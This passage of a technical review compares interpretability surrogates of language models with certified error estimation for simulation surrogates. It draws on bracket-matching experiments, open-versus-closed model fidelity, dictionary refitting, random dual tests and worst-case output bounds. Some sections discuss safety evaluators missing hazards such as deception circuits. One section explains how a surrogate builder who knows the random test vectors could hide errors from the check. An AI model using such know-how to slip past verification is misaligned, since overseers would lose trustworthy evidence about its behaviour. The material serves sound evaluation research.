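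Friedman and colleagues consider two explanations for the gaps. The surrogate may have been fitted on too narrow a set of inputs, in which case adding new ones should help. Or the full model may represent an important feature so weakly that the surrogate may drop it whatever data it is fitted on. The made-up example fits the second explanation. Component *a* is still larger than *b* on the new inputs, so a refitted surrogate would keep *a* and drop *b* again.

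### Code completion and other tasks

To see whether the effect was limited to brackets, Friedman and colleagues trained larger models, with four layers and four heads per layer, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They then simplified one head at a time and tested the simplified models on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models consistently agreed with the full model less in these languages than in Java.

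How far agreement fell depended heavily on what the model was predicting. When each head's keys and queries were cut from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement fell most on words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the unseen languages. This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Agreement also fell on closing brackets, while blank spaces and Java's reserved words were less affected. The paper's explanation is that copying and bracket matching require the model to use one feature precisely, whereas it can predict a space from several nearby clues.

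Some kinds of new input did not visibly reduce agreement between the simplified and original models. Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than the models had seen, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code helps to identify the bracket. In a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was also no gap between the simplified and original models when the test combined the verb "jump" with other words for the first time. Earlier work had found that models that succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted on those verbs would also cover "jump". Longer commands produced a small gap.

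These were small models, and simplifying a single head is a milder change than replacing every MLP in a language model. The results show that high agreement can fail to carry over to new inputs, but they don't show how often it fails in large models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that interpretability researchers should run tests of this kind routinely, because checking an explanation only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. They propose changing the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts do not. This test is demanding, but it covers only the changes that researchers think to try.

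### Missed hazards and false alarms

If a surrogate lacks a hazard that the full model has, an evaluator who inspects the surrogate may wrongly clear the full model. If the surrogate shows a hazard that the full model lacks, the evaluator may raise a false alarm or spend months repairing a fault that exists only in the surrogate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes both problems and argues that finding no "deception circuit" in a surrogate does not show that the full model has none.

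Whether it is more dangerous for a surrogate to generalise worse or better than the original depends on whether evaluators fear an ability or a mistake. If they fear that a model can carry out a long, nested plan for an attack, a surrogate that generalises worse, like the four-dimensional one, would understate the danger. If they fear that a medical model will lose track of a complicated list of drug interactions, that surrogate would exaggerate the danger, and one like one-hot attention would hide it by performing better than the original.

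In the bracket experiment, two simplifications of the same attention head erred in opposite directions on the same more deeply nested sentences, and their agreement on familiar structures could not be used to predict which way each would err. A surrogate known to exaggerate every hazard would still be useful, because if it showed no hazard, the full model would have none either. The experiment gives no grounds for assuming that a surrogate will err only in that direction.

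Friedman and colleagues point out that companies routinely compress language models to run them more cheaply. People then use the surrogate itself, so a hazard that appears only in the compressed copy can affect them, and safety tests on the original would miss it. Good performance on the intended task does not rule out such hazards. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) report that an imitation of a medical model had high task fidelity but gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial test prompts, compared with 66% for the model it copied.

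### An open model in place of a closed one

Researchers outside the large AI companies often cannot see inside the closed model they want to understand, so they study a different model whose weights are public and hope that the findings carry over. The surrogate here is a complete model that nobody fitted to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), based on work at Meta, measured how far such findings carry over.

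They used tasks with a fixed set of answers. On BoolQ, for example, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". Its log-odds are

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false),

which anyone can calculate if the company reports the probabilities. They then compared models at four levels:

- Prediction fidelity is agreement on the log-odds ℓ across questions.
- Attribution fidelity is agreement on how much ℓ changes when they delete one sentence from the prompt.
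- Mechanistic fidelity is agreement on what happens inside the models, such as how far the deletion moves the final internal vector or which words receive attention.
- Cross-level fidelity is how well one model's internal measurements predict the other's attributions.

For BoolQ, Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement by r², the squared correlation, which is one for a perfect straight-line relation and zero for none. The eleven models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The other tasks were ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, WinoGrande, which asks for the right word to fill a blank, and RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. The table gives the median over pairs of models. ANLI and RACE have more than two answers, so their figures use a related coefficient and cannot be compared in size with the others. The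 last three columns cover only the five open models whose internals they measured.

| Test | Prediction | Attribution | Attention | Size of internal change | Alignment with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.201 |
| BoolQ, deleting words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.538 | 0.019 |
| ANLI, hardest round | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
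| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.668 | 0.016 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.777 | 0.094 |

Prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across all the settings tested. Measurement noise does not explain the BoolQ result. Repeated measurements of the attributions agreed at 0.913 or better, and shuffled attributions agreed at 0.175, so the BoolQ median of 0.451 is far from both.

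The last two columns help to explain the low attribution scores. The log-odds are a projection of the final internal vector z onto a fixed direction v, so ℓ = z · v. If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, the attribution is

Δℓ = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. The models largely agreed on how big a change each deletion caused, but much less on how far that change pointed towards one answer or the other. A large change at right angles to v has no effect on the answer, much as the large error on the heated rod had no effect on its mean temperature.

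Attention was even less informative. The models had similar attention patterns (median r² of 0.904 on BoolQ), but one model's average attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that neither prediction fidelity nor mechanistic fidelity implies attribution fidelity. A reviewer who found similar attention patterns in an open and a closed model would learn almost nothing about which sentences drive the closed model's answers.

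Their follow-up complicates the idea that the models agree on answers but disagree on reasons. If two models both usually answer correctly, their log-odds form one cluster for true statements and another for false ones, and the distance between the clusters is enough to produce a high correlation. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", prediction fidelity fell to 0.498, compared with 0.428 for attribution. Among those whose answer is "false", it was 0.407, compared with 0.429 for attribution. When they kept only questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was more than twice prediction fidelity. So part of the original gap reflects shared knowledge of the answers, which raises the prediction score but cancels out of the attribution score because that score is based on differences. A high prediction score is still poor evidence of a high attribution score, but the gap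 between them depends on which questions are used.

Another experiment, which bears more directly on new conditions, used 400 questions from ANLI and replaced the standard instructions at the start of the prompt with each of ten alternatives. Mean agreement between the surrogate and the full model on the log-odds rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but their agreement on how much the new instructions shifted each answer was only 0.092. The surrogate's response to new instructions would therefore be a poor predictor of the full model's.

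A surrogate can still be informative on some inputs. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time on the third of BoolQ prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Its confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

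These results cover only short answers from a fixed list. Deleting sentences can also produce odd prompts from which we learn little about normal use. The method needs the closed model's probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose probabilities users cannot obtain.

### Refitting a dictionary to new inputs

If a surrogate fails because it was fitted to familiar data, its builders can try refitting it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* for the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, where each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.

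Their analysis starts from the r directions that carry most of the activations' squared size. Call the space they span on new inputs S, and the corresponding space for the dictionary T. When the inputs change, the model may start using directions that the dictionary barely covers. Lim and colleagues measure the misalignment by a distance Δ between S and T, and compare how much of the new activations is lost by projecting onto T rather than S. They prove that the extra loss lies between

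(γ/2)Δ² and ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)Δ².

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest mean squared sizes of the new activations along their principal directions, and γ is the drop in this quantity between the r-th direction and the next. As long as γ is positive, any misalignment increases the reconstruction error by a limited amount. In a small test network, both the distance and the reconstruction error grew steadily as the researchers shifted the inputs further from the training data.

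The repair first rotates the dictionary so that its main directions line up with those of the new activations, then adjusts individual directions to reconstruct those activations better. The encoder stays fixed, so each input activates the same features as before. The procedure needs about 2,048 unlabelled activation vectors and took half a second for GPT-2 Small.

On prompts designed to make models state falsehoods, substituting a transcoder's reconstruction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's loss by 0.0473 before the repair and by 0.0014 after it. A second measure, of how much the model's output depends on the features the surrogate ranks as most important, rose from 0.737 to 0.963. The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B with a publicly available sparse autoencoder, where the change in loss fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602 and the second measure rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

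In one of their checks, the bound covered the wrong quantity. Applying only the first step to GPT-2 Small reduced the estimated distance Δ from 7.63 to zero, the best possible value, but the second measure worsened, from 0.74 to 0.44. The theorem limits how much of the activations the dictionary loses, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionary's features account for the model's output. The features accounted for the output better than before only after the second step, which let the distance rise to 1.59.

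Refitting also requires activations from the new inputs, so it can repair a surrogate once someone notices users sending a new kind of prompt, but it can't protect against the first such prompt.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on simple tasks where several rules fit the familiar data perfectly but give different answers on new data. They predicted which rule each model would follow using only its attention patterns on familiar data. Disabling these patterns sometimes showed that they suppressed the rule they were associated with, so a pattern could be a reliable sign of a behaviour without causing it. But researchers can learn what a pattern indicates only by observing how comparable models behave on the new data, which requires someone to have already thought of that data.

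## Estimating many outputs at once with random tests

An engineer who has the full equation can check more outputs by solving one dual problem for each. Every dual problem is linear, even if the full model is not. For a given heat load they all share one matrix, so a solver can factorise it once and reuse the result. This makes it practical to check twenty outputs, but the motor housing has a million temperatures, and solving a million dual problems would take far more work than running the full model.

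*Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (2025) describes a shortcut for long lists of outputs. The residual equals the matrix times the error, so one can solve that equation once for the error and use it to compute the error in every output. But solving it exactly takes as much work as running the full model, which defeats the purpose of a surrogate.

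### Combining named outputs into one

Practitioners with several outputs often combine them and solve a single dual problem for the combination. Simply adding the outputs is unsafe because their errors can cancel. *Mathematical modeling and numerical multigoal-oriented a posteriori error control and adaptivity* (Beuchler, Demircan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three outputs with errors of 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero although all three outputs are wrong.

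The remedy is to give each output a weight with the same sign as its error. For linear outputs J₁, …, J_n, the combined functional is

J_c = w₁J₁ + … + w_nJ_n, with wᵢ = ωᵢ × sign(Jᵢ(u) − Jᵢ(ũ)),

where the user chooses the positive numbers ωᵢ. The error in J_c is then the sum of ωᵢ|Jᵢ(u) − Jᵢ(ũ)|, which is 4 in the example if every ωᵢ is one. Because no term is negative, this total also limits the error in each output. Beuchler and colleagues set ωᵢ to 1/|Jᵢ(ũ)|, which makes the total a sum of relative errors and stops an output with large values from swamping the rest.

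*Multigoal-Oriented Error Estimates for Non-linear Problems* (2018) allows other combinations of the errors, using any smooth function of their absolute values that is zero when all the errors are zero and strictly increases with each absolute error. The product of the errors does not qualify, because one exact output makes it zero however wrong the others are.

The weights depend on the signs of the errors, which nobody knows without the true solution u. Practitioners therefore compute a more accurate solution in a richer space and use it in place of u. If this solution gives an output value closer to the true one than the surrogate's, both values lie on the same side of the surrogate's, so the sign is right. An older method gets the signs by solving the equation for the error. For linear equations with linear outputs, the two methods coincide, according to a 2024 overview by Endtmayer and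 colleagues.

The signs and the error estimate both depend on the saturation assumption, that the richer solution's error is smaller than the original's by at least some fixed fraction. Endtmayer and colleagues reported in 2018 that, in a test with one output, the estimate approached the true error when they used it to choose where to refine the mesh. When they refined the mesh uniformly, the estimate was only 10–20% of the true error, probably because the richer solution was hardly better than the original.

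Combining outputs replaces many dual problems with one, plus the work of finding the signs. But the combined functional covers only the outputs included in it.

### Gaussian tests of the error

Smetana, Zahm and Patera's estimator does not need a list of outputs, because it weights the errors at random. They write the full model as Au = f, with A for the matrix, and use K for the number of tests. For each test, they draw a vector Z whose N entries g₁, …, g_N are independent standard normal numbers. The result of the test is Zᵀe, the sum of all the errors multiplied by these random weights. Its square is

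(Zᵀe)² = the sum of gᵢ²eᵢ² over all i, plus the sum of gᵢgⱼeᵢeⱼ over all pairs i ≠ j.

Over many draws, gᵢ² averages one and gᵢgⱼ averages zero for i ≠ j, so (Zᵀe)² is an unbiased estimate of the sum of the squared errors, ‖e‖². For example, if the errors at two points are 1 and −1, their mean is zero, but the random test gives (g₁ − g₂)², which averages 2.

A single draw gives a very noisy estimate, so they average K of them:

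Δ² = [(Z₁ᵀe)² + … + (Z_Kᵀe)²]/K.

Each Zᵀe is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation ‖e‖. The ratio Δ/‖e‖ therefore has the same distribution for every nonzero error e and any number of unknowns N. Smetana and colleagues prove that the probability of Δ being wrong by more than a factor w, in either direction, is at most

(√e/w)^K

for K ≥ 3 and w > √e. In this formula, e is Euler's number and √e is about 1.65. For w = 10, each additional test divides the bound by about six.

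The same draws can be used for many errors. A reduced heat model has a different error for each heat load, and for S loads the probability of at least one failure is at most S times the probability for one. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have at least three tests and

K ≥ ln(S/δ)/ln(w/√e).

The table gives the number of tests for δ = 0.0001.

| Parameter values | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 4 | Within a factor of 10 |
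|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 million | 120 | 26 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 155 | 34 | 17 |

Seventeen tests are enough to estimate the error norm for a billion parameter values within a factor of 10, with a failure probability of 0.0001. For a factor of 2, the bound gives 155 tests, but a sharper standard bound for the same distribution gives 95.

Because K grows only with the logarithm of S, the method suits models with many parameters. In *Randomized residual-based error estimators for the Proper Generalized Decomposition approximation*, Smetana and Zahm (2019) extend it to a different type of surrogate and test it on an elasticity problem with 20 parameters. If each parameter could take ten values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and the formula above would require 31 tests for a factor of 10.

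### Random dual problems

Nobody can compute Zᵀe directly, because e is unknown. The identity used for a single output applies here too. If Y solves the dual problem

AᵀY = Z,

then Zᵀe = Yᵀr, where r is the residual. The only change from an ordinary dual problem is that the right-hand side is a random vector instead of the chosen output l. The estimate requires no stability constant.

The user can also choose the covariance matrix Σ of the random vectors, and Δ then estimates the square root of eᵀΣe. Taking Σ = llᵀ makes every Z a random multiple of l, which gives the ordinary dual problem for the output defined by l. If Σ is built from a short list of outputs, Δ misses any error that does not affect those outputs. Covering outputs that nobody named requires an invertible Σ, such as the identity matrix or the matrix of an energy norm.

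Solving K dual problems exactly for each heat load would take more work than running the full model. Smetana and colleagues therefore build a reduced model of the dual problems as well. They solve the dual problems exactly for a few selected loads and combine those solutions to approximate the ones for other loads. The user then solves one small system of equations for each new load, whatever the value of K.

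These approximate dual solutions add an error. If the estimate they give can differ from Δ by a factor of up to α, the guarantee weakens from a factor of w to a factor of αw. Finding α exactly would require computing Δ for every load. Smetana and colleagues instead estimate it on a training sample of loads, using a larger reduced model in place of the full one. The weaker guarantee therefore depends on how well the sample represents the other loads and on how accurate the larger reduced model is.

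They also prove a bound that uses only the residuals of the dual problems, so it doesn't require comparing Δ with the fast estimate. But with a million unknowns, the relative residual of every dual solution must be below about 0.001 for every load, which they say can be too demanding in practice.

### Results on a resonating system

They tested the estimator on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a fixed frequency. The full model had 10,100 unknowns and the surrogates had 10 to 30. The two parameters were the squared wavenumber and one describing how the medium's properties depend on direction. The system resonates at certain combinations of these parameters. Near a resonance, the stability constant approaches zero, so a bound that divides the residual by this constant becomes extremely loose.

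They first solved the dual problems exactly and compared Δ with the true error at 10,000 random parameter values, for five sets of random vectors. With five tests and a failure probability of 0.01, the theory guarantees that Δ is within a factor of about 26 of the true error, but every estimate was within a factor of about 6.5. With ten tests, the guaranteed factor is about 6.5, and every estimate was within a factor of about 3.3.

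They then used approximate dual solutions and repeated the experiment 100 times, with new random vectors, training samples and test values each time. All the estimates stayed within the wider range αw. The reduced dual model needed a little more than half as many basis vectors as the surrogate for a guaranteed factor of about 20, and about twice as many as the surrogate for a factor of 2 or 3.

The fast estimate was least reliable at a small share of parameter values, apparently because of the resonances. Its largest discrepancy was erratic and much greater than the 99th percentile. Smetana and colleagues therefore advise building the dual model until 97.5% to 99% of the training values meet the chosen tolerance. This keeps the dual model small but leaves the estimate unchecked at the remaining values, where the surrogate may also be least accurate.

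### Reaching outputs that nobody named

An estimate of the error norm covers linear outputs that nobody listed in advance, as does the bound from the residual and the stability constant. Suppose that Δ is 0.01 degrees for the motor housing, Σ is the identity matrix, and the guarantee is a factor of 10. Then, with high probability, ‖e‖ is at most 0.1, so |lᵀe| ≤ 0.1‖l‖ for every l. In that case, no single temperature, including the gasket's, is wrong by more than 0.1 degrees, and the average of any hundred temperatures is wrong by at most 0.01 degrees. The engineer can choose the output after seeing the random vectors, because this choice does not affect e.

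The 17 measurements can do this even though they leave 999,983 dimensions of error undetected, three more than a certificate on 20 chosen outputs. If the error is already fixed when someone draws the vectors, the probability that it lies exactly in the undetected space is zero. The failure bound limits the probability that it lies close enough to that space to make Δ far too small.

### A large error among many small ones

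An error norm can stay almost the same when one of the errors becomes much larger. Suppose each of the million temperatures is wrong by 0.01 degrees. The error norm is then √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10. If one error rises to a full degree, the norm rises only to about 10.05. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 2 cannot reveal this change.

Adding tests reduces the random error only slowly. The relative random error of Δ² is about √(2/K), so even with 20,000 tests it would be about 1%, as large as the hot spot's effect on the squared norm. The guarantee is still correct, but if Δ is 10 and the factor is 2, it rules out only temperature errors of more than 20 degrees.

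The certificate for a language model's average loss has a similar weakness. In the heat model, an engineer could give the region around the hot spot more weight in Σ, but only if they already suspected a problem there.

### Fixing the surrogate before drawing the tests

The failure bound assumes that the error does not depend on the random vectors. Someone who knows the vectors while building the surrogate can deliberately violate this assumption. Given 17 vectors in a million dimensions, the builder can take almost any error and remove its components along those vectors. The remaining error gives Δ = 0, although the removal typically reduces the error's squared size by only about 17 millionths. Because the vectors are the same for every heat load, the builder can do this for all of them.

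A builder can also lose the independence between the surrogate and the random vectors without meaning to cheat. Smetana and colleagues consider using Δ to find the parameter value where the surrogate is worst and improving it there. The new surrogate's error depends on the vectors used to improve it, so the original bound no longer applies. Drawing new vectors at every step would solve the problem, but they say this generally takes too much computation. The alternative is to increase K enough for the bound to cover every surrogate the procedure could have produced.

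Increasing K works well if the possible surrogates form a finite list. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 surrogates prepared in advance, each with a billion parameter values, raises the number of tests for a factor of 10 from 17 to 21. There is no such list when a surrogate is trained by adjusting continuous weights to reduce Δ, and the training could unintentionally move the error into the undetected directions. A final check with newly drawn vectors, after all training has ended, would avoid this. This order also matters when an opponent chooses the tests.

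### What a neural network would need

Smetana and colleagues say their method requires little of the full model beyond an equation with a well-defined solution and an adjoint. They think it might extend to more complex problems, but a trained network poses a different difficulty.

For a language model, a Gaussian test would require a randomly weighted sum of the surrogate's errors over every possible prompt, which is impossible to compute directly. The dual identity would avoid the sum only if the model's response probabilities satisfied a known equation across all prompts, and if testers could compute the residual and the dual solutions without running the model on every prompt. Such an equation is not generally known for trained networks. Using the layer equations for a single prompt instead would not help, because it takes about as much work as comparing the two models directly.

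Even with a suitable equation, the random-dual method would suffer the same dilution as in the heat model unless the chosen norm gave rare prompts enough weight. Its guarantee would also cover only outputs that are linear in the response probabilities, such as the probability of a hazardous response.

Researchers have applied dual-weighted residuals to networks for other purposes. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (2026) treats a network's layers as steps in solving a differential equation. It estimates how much error the finite number of steps causes in one functional, and uses that estimate to build the network layer by layer. *Multigoal-oriented dual-weighted-residual error estimation using deep neural networks* (2021) combines several outputs into one functional, but its networks approximate the solutions of differential equations and are not the full model. Neither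 paper uses random dual problems to test a surrogate for a trained network, and no other published work appears to either.

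## Bounding the worst error over a declared set of outputs

Random tests estimate the error norm, which hardly changes when one temperature among a million is badly wrong. Checking a list of outputs catches that error only if the list includes that temperature. Van Brummelen and colleagues propose an approach between these two, in which the user defines a set of outputs by a rule and estimates the largest error in the set. An engineer worried about one corner of the motor housing could declare the set of all weighted averages of the temperatures there, which is infinite but doesn't have to be listed.

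### The support function

Write e = u − ũ for the surrogate's error and O for the declared set. Each member j of O is a continuous linear output, so its error is j(e). The worst-case error is

s(O, e) = the largest value of j(e) over all j in O.

This is a function of e, called the support function of O. The method requires O to be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). Including these averages does not raise the worst error, because the error in a weighted average of two outputs never exceeds the larger of their errors. O must also be bounded, since otherwise the worst error could be infinite.

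The definition uses signed errors, so the worst case can leave out a large negative error. If two outputs have errors of −3 and 1, the worst case is 1. Including −j whenever O includes j fixes this, and the worst case becomes 3. The sets below all include these negatives.

| Declared set O | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| One output | Size of the error in that output |
| A finite list and its weighted averages | Largest error on the list |
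| Weighted integrals over a region, with weights of size at most one | Norm of the error within the region |
| Every continuous linear output of size at most one | Norm of the whole error |

The first row is the classical goal-oriented method, and the last is the error norm. Suppose a model has only two temperatures, with errors of 3 and 4. If only the two temperatures are declared as outputs, the worst error is 4. Declaring every weighted sum of them whose weights have a Euclidean norm of at most one raises the worst error to 5, the norm of (3, 4). The worst output has weights 0.6 and 0.8, in proportion to the errors, and its error is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

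### Finding the worst output

The worst member of O depends on e, which nobody knows. In these experiments, the surrogate is a finite-element solution on a coarse mesh, and the full model is the differential equation itself. For a set of weighted integrals over a region, the procedure is as follows:

1. Solve the equation on the current mesh to get ũ.
2. Divide every cell into four and solve again to get a finer solution û. The difference ê = û − ũ approximates the error.
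3. Find the output in O with the largest error when ê replaces e. Its weight at each point of the region is ê divided by the norm of ê over the region.
4. Solve the dual problem for this output on the finer mesh, and apply the residual of ũ to the dual solution ẑ. The result is the estimate of the worst-case error.
5. Split the estimate into local contributions, select the smallest group that accounts for at least half of their total size, and refine the mesh there. Then return to the first step.

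Each round requires solving only one dual problem, however many outputs O contains. Its right-hand side changes between rounds because refining the mesh changes the error and therefore the worst output.

The estimate is the distance between the coarse and fine solutions over the region, which can be computed without solving a dual problem. Since û satisfies the equation on the finer mesh, the residual of ũ applied to ẑ equals the chosen output applied to ê, which is the norm of ê over the region. The dual solution is still useful for the fifth step, where it shows which cells outside the region cause errors inside it.

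### Four experiments

In the first experiment, van Brummelen and colleagues solved the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat conduction, on a square. The exact solution was sin(6πx) sin(6πy), and the declared outputs were weighted integrals over a smaller square with a sixteenth of the area. With polynomials of degree one in each cell, the estimate was about 25% below the true error on the coarsest mesh and about 10% below it on every finer mesh. With degrees two to four, they could see no difference between the estimate and the true error in their plot.

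These figures fit the way the estimate works. On a fine enough mesh, halving the cell width reduces the error for degree one to about a quarter, so the distance between the two solutions must be between 75% and 125% of the coarse solution's error. For degree four, the error falls to about 1/32, so the estimate is within about 3% of the coarse solution's error.

In the second experiment, the domain was L-shaped, and the solution's slope became infinite at the inner corner, outside the region of interest. With such a corner, quadrupling the number of unknowns by uniform refinement divides the error by only about 2.5, whatever the polynomial degree. The adaptive procedure restored the usual rates, dividing the error by about 4 for degree one and 32 for degree four. The estimates generally stayed close to the true error.

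The last two experiments modelled the pressure of a fluid in porous rock. The outputs were weighted totals of the flow through two sides of a square, where the prescribed pressure had two sharp peaks that the mesh could not represent exactly. Lacking an exact solution, the researchers compared their estimates with one from a much finer mesh. The two differed noticeably only when the rock's permeability varied from place to place, and then only for degree one on the two coarsest meshes. On uniform meshes, quadrupling the number of unknowns only halved the error, whatever the degree. With adaptive refinement in rock of constant permeability, the same increase divided the error by about 8 for degree one and 512 for degree four.

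The third experiment also included two quantities labelled as bounds, which add up the absolute values of the local contributions. One was almost equal to the estimate, and the other was typically at least twice as large. Both are upper bounds on the estimate but not on the true error, because they rely on the finer solution û. If a heat load varies too finely for either mesh to resolve, the coarse and fine solutions can agree and both be wrong.

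### Turning the estimate into a guarantee

A guaranteed worst case requires a bound on the true error. *New bounding techniques for goal-oriented error estimation applied to linear problems* (2017) describes one way to get such a bound. The analyst constructs an approximate solution and a flux that satisfy every equation except the law connecting them. For heat flow, this law makes the flux proportional to the slope of the temperature.

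On the heated rod, where −u″ = f, take any function q with −q′ = f. If ũ has the correct temperatures at both ends, integration by parts shows that the integral of (u′ − ũ′)(q − u′) is zero. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖u′ − ũ′‖² + ‖q − u′‖² = ‖q − ũ′‖².

This is the Prager–Synge equality. Its right-hand side contains no unknowns, so it gives a guaranteed upper bound on the error in the slope without a stability constant. *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations* (2021) traces fully computable guaranteed bounds in general to the same idea of a flux that balances the load.

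To bound the error in one output, the analyst can multiply this bound by a similar one for the dual solution. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026) proves such a guarantee and calls it pessimistic by construction, because multiplying two norms discards any cancellation between the two errors. For a declared set, the dual bound must hold for the dual solution of every output in the set.

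Zahm, Billaud-Friess and Nouy (2016), in *Projection based model order reduction methods for the estimation of vector-valued variables*, derive a guarantee of this kind for reduced models. Their output can be an entire function, such as the solution along a boundary. The norm of the error in that function is the worst error over all linear outputs of the function with size at most one, so it too is a support function. They bound it by

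‖r‖ρ/α,

where r is the residual, α is the stability constant, and ρ is the largest residual that the approximate dual solutions leave for any output in the set. When the set is very large, their algorithm can look for the output with the largest dual residual and add the dual solution for that output alone to the reduced model. They warn that anyone who drops α because it is hard to compute no longer has a certified bound.

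### Outputs outside the set

A worst-case bound over O also gives some information about an output j outside it. For any k in O,

j(e) = k(e) + (j − k)(e).

The first term is at most s(O, e), and the second is at most ‖j − k‖‖e‖. Choosing the k closest to j gives

|j(e)| ≤ s(O, e) + d(j, O)‖e‖,

where d(j, O) is the distance from j to the set. van Brummelen and colleagues do not derive this bound, but it follows directly from their definition.

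Imagine a housing model with three temperatures, at the bolt, a bearing and the gasket. The engineer declares the bolt and bearing temperatures, which are wrong by at most 0.01 degrees. A colleague later asks about an average with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the last for the gasket. The nearest member of O has weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0, so the distance is 0.1. If the error norm is at most 2 degrees, the new average is wrong by at most

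0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21 degrees.

The norm bound alone would give 1.30 degrees. For the gasket temperature itself, the distance is one and the bound is 2.01 degrees, slightly worse than the norm bound of 2 degrees. Declaring O therefore helps only with outputs close to it.

Without a bound on ‖e‖, the second term could be arbitrarily large. If the gasket temperature is wrong by 1,000 degrees, the new average is wrong by about 100 degrees, even though the worst error over O is still 0.01. A small distance to the set doesn't limit the error in a new output unless the engineer can also bound ‖e‖, using the residual and stability constant, the Prager–Synge equality or, with high probability, random tests.

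The bound can also be needlessly loose for outputs that are outside O only because they are too large. The sum of the bolt and bearing temperatures is 0.71 away from the set, which gives a bound of 1.42 degrees. Doubling every member of O brings the sum inside the set and reduces the bound to 0.02 degrees.

### What to put in the set

Adding outputs to O can never reduce the worst-case error. In the earlier example, each of the million temperatures is wrong by 0.01 degrees. If O contains the individual temperatures and their weighted averages, the worst-case error is 0.01 degrees. It rises to 10 degrees if O contains every output whose weights have a Euclidean norm of at most one. The worst output is then the sum of all the temperatures divided by 1,000, which the engineer may have no reason to care about.

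The smaller set also detects the hot spot that the norm missed. When one error rises to one degree, the worst case over the individual temperatures rises from 0.01 to 1. The engineer does not need to know where the hot spot is, but the finer solution must be accurate enough to reveal it.

Comparing errors across outputs with different units requires a common scale. The engineer can divide each output's error by the largest error acceptable for that output. If the largest of these ratios is below one, every output is within its tolerance.

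Most recent work on multiple outputs still uses finite lists. *Multi-goal-oriented anisotropic error control and mesh adaptivity for time-dependent convection-dominated problems* (2025) combines the outputs into one sum, weighting each by the estimated sign of its error. Becker, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Multigoal-oriented adaptive finite element methods with convergence rates*, avoid estimating signs by solving the dual problem of a different output on each successive mesh. They prove that the sum of their error estimates falls at the best possible rate, but these estimates bound the true errors only up to an unspecified constant. The rate depends on the output whose dual solution is hardest to approximate, so adding one difficult output can slow convergence for the whole list.

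Declared sets are useful for language models too. If O contains the probability of every event defined by prompts and responses, the worst-case error is the total variation distance between the two models, which Pinsker's inequality bounds. This bound is still too loose for rare responses.

The average loss can hide large errors on a small group of sequences, and a different choice of O addresses this. Let O contain the mean loss gap over every group that makes up at least 1% of the test distribution. The worst case is then the mean gap among the worst 1% of sequences. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 test sequences have a gap of 0.5 bits and the other 100 have a gap of 10 bits. The overall mean is 0.595 bits, which by itself does not rule out a group of this size having the maximum gap of 16.97 bits. The estimated worst case is 10 bits, and it bounds the mean gap of every group in O, including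 groups nobody has thought of. This estimate is still subject to sampling error, and finding failures on inputs outside the test distribution requires a search.

### Threshold events

Engineers often want a yes-or-no output, such as whether the bolt gets hotter than 120 degrees, which can be coded as one for yes and zero for no. If the full model gives 120.1 degrees and the surrogate gives 119.9, the surrogate's temperature is wrong by 0.2 degrees, but its yes-or-no output is wrong by one. Because this output jumps at the threshold, it is not a continuous linear output, so even the largest set in the table does not contain it.

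A certificate on the temperature can still show whether the full model crosses the 120-degree threshold when the surrogate's temperature is far enough from it. If the surrogate gives 118 degrees and the error is at most half a degree, the full model stays below 120. If the surrogate gives between 119.5 and 120.5 degrees, the full model could be on either side of 120. The same problem arises with a language model set to always give its most likely answer. If the full model gives a hazardous answer a probability of 0.51 and a harmless one 0.49, a surrogate with these probabilities reversed is off by only 0.02 on each but always gives the harmless answer.

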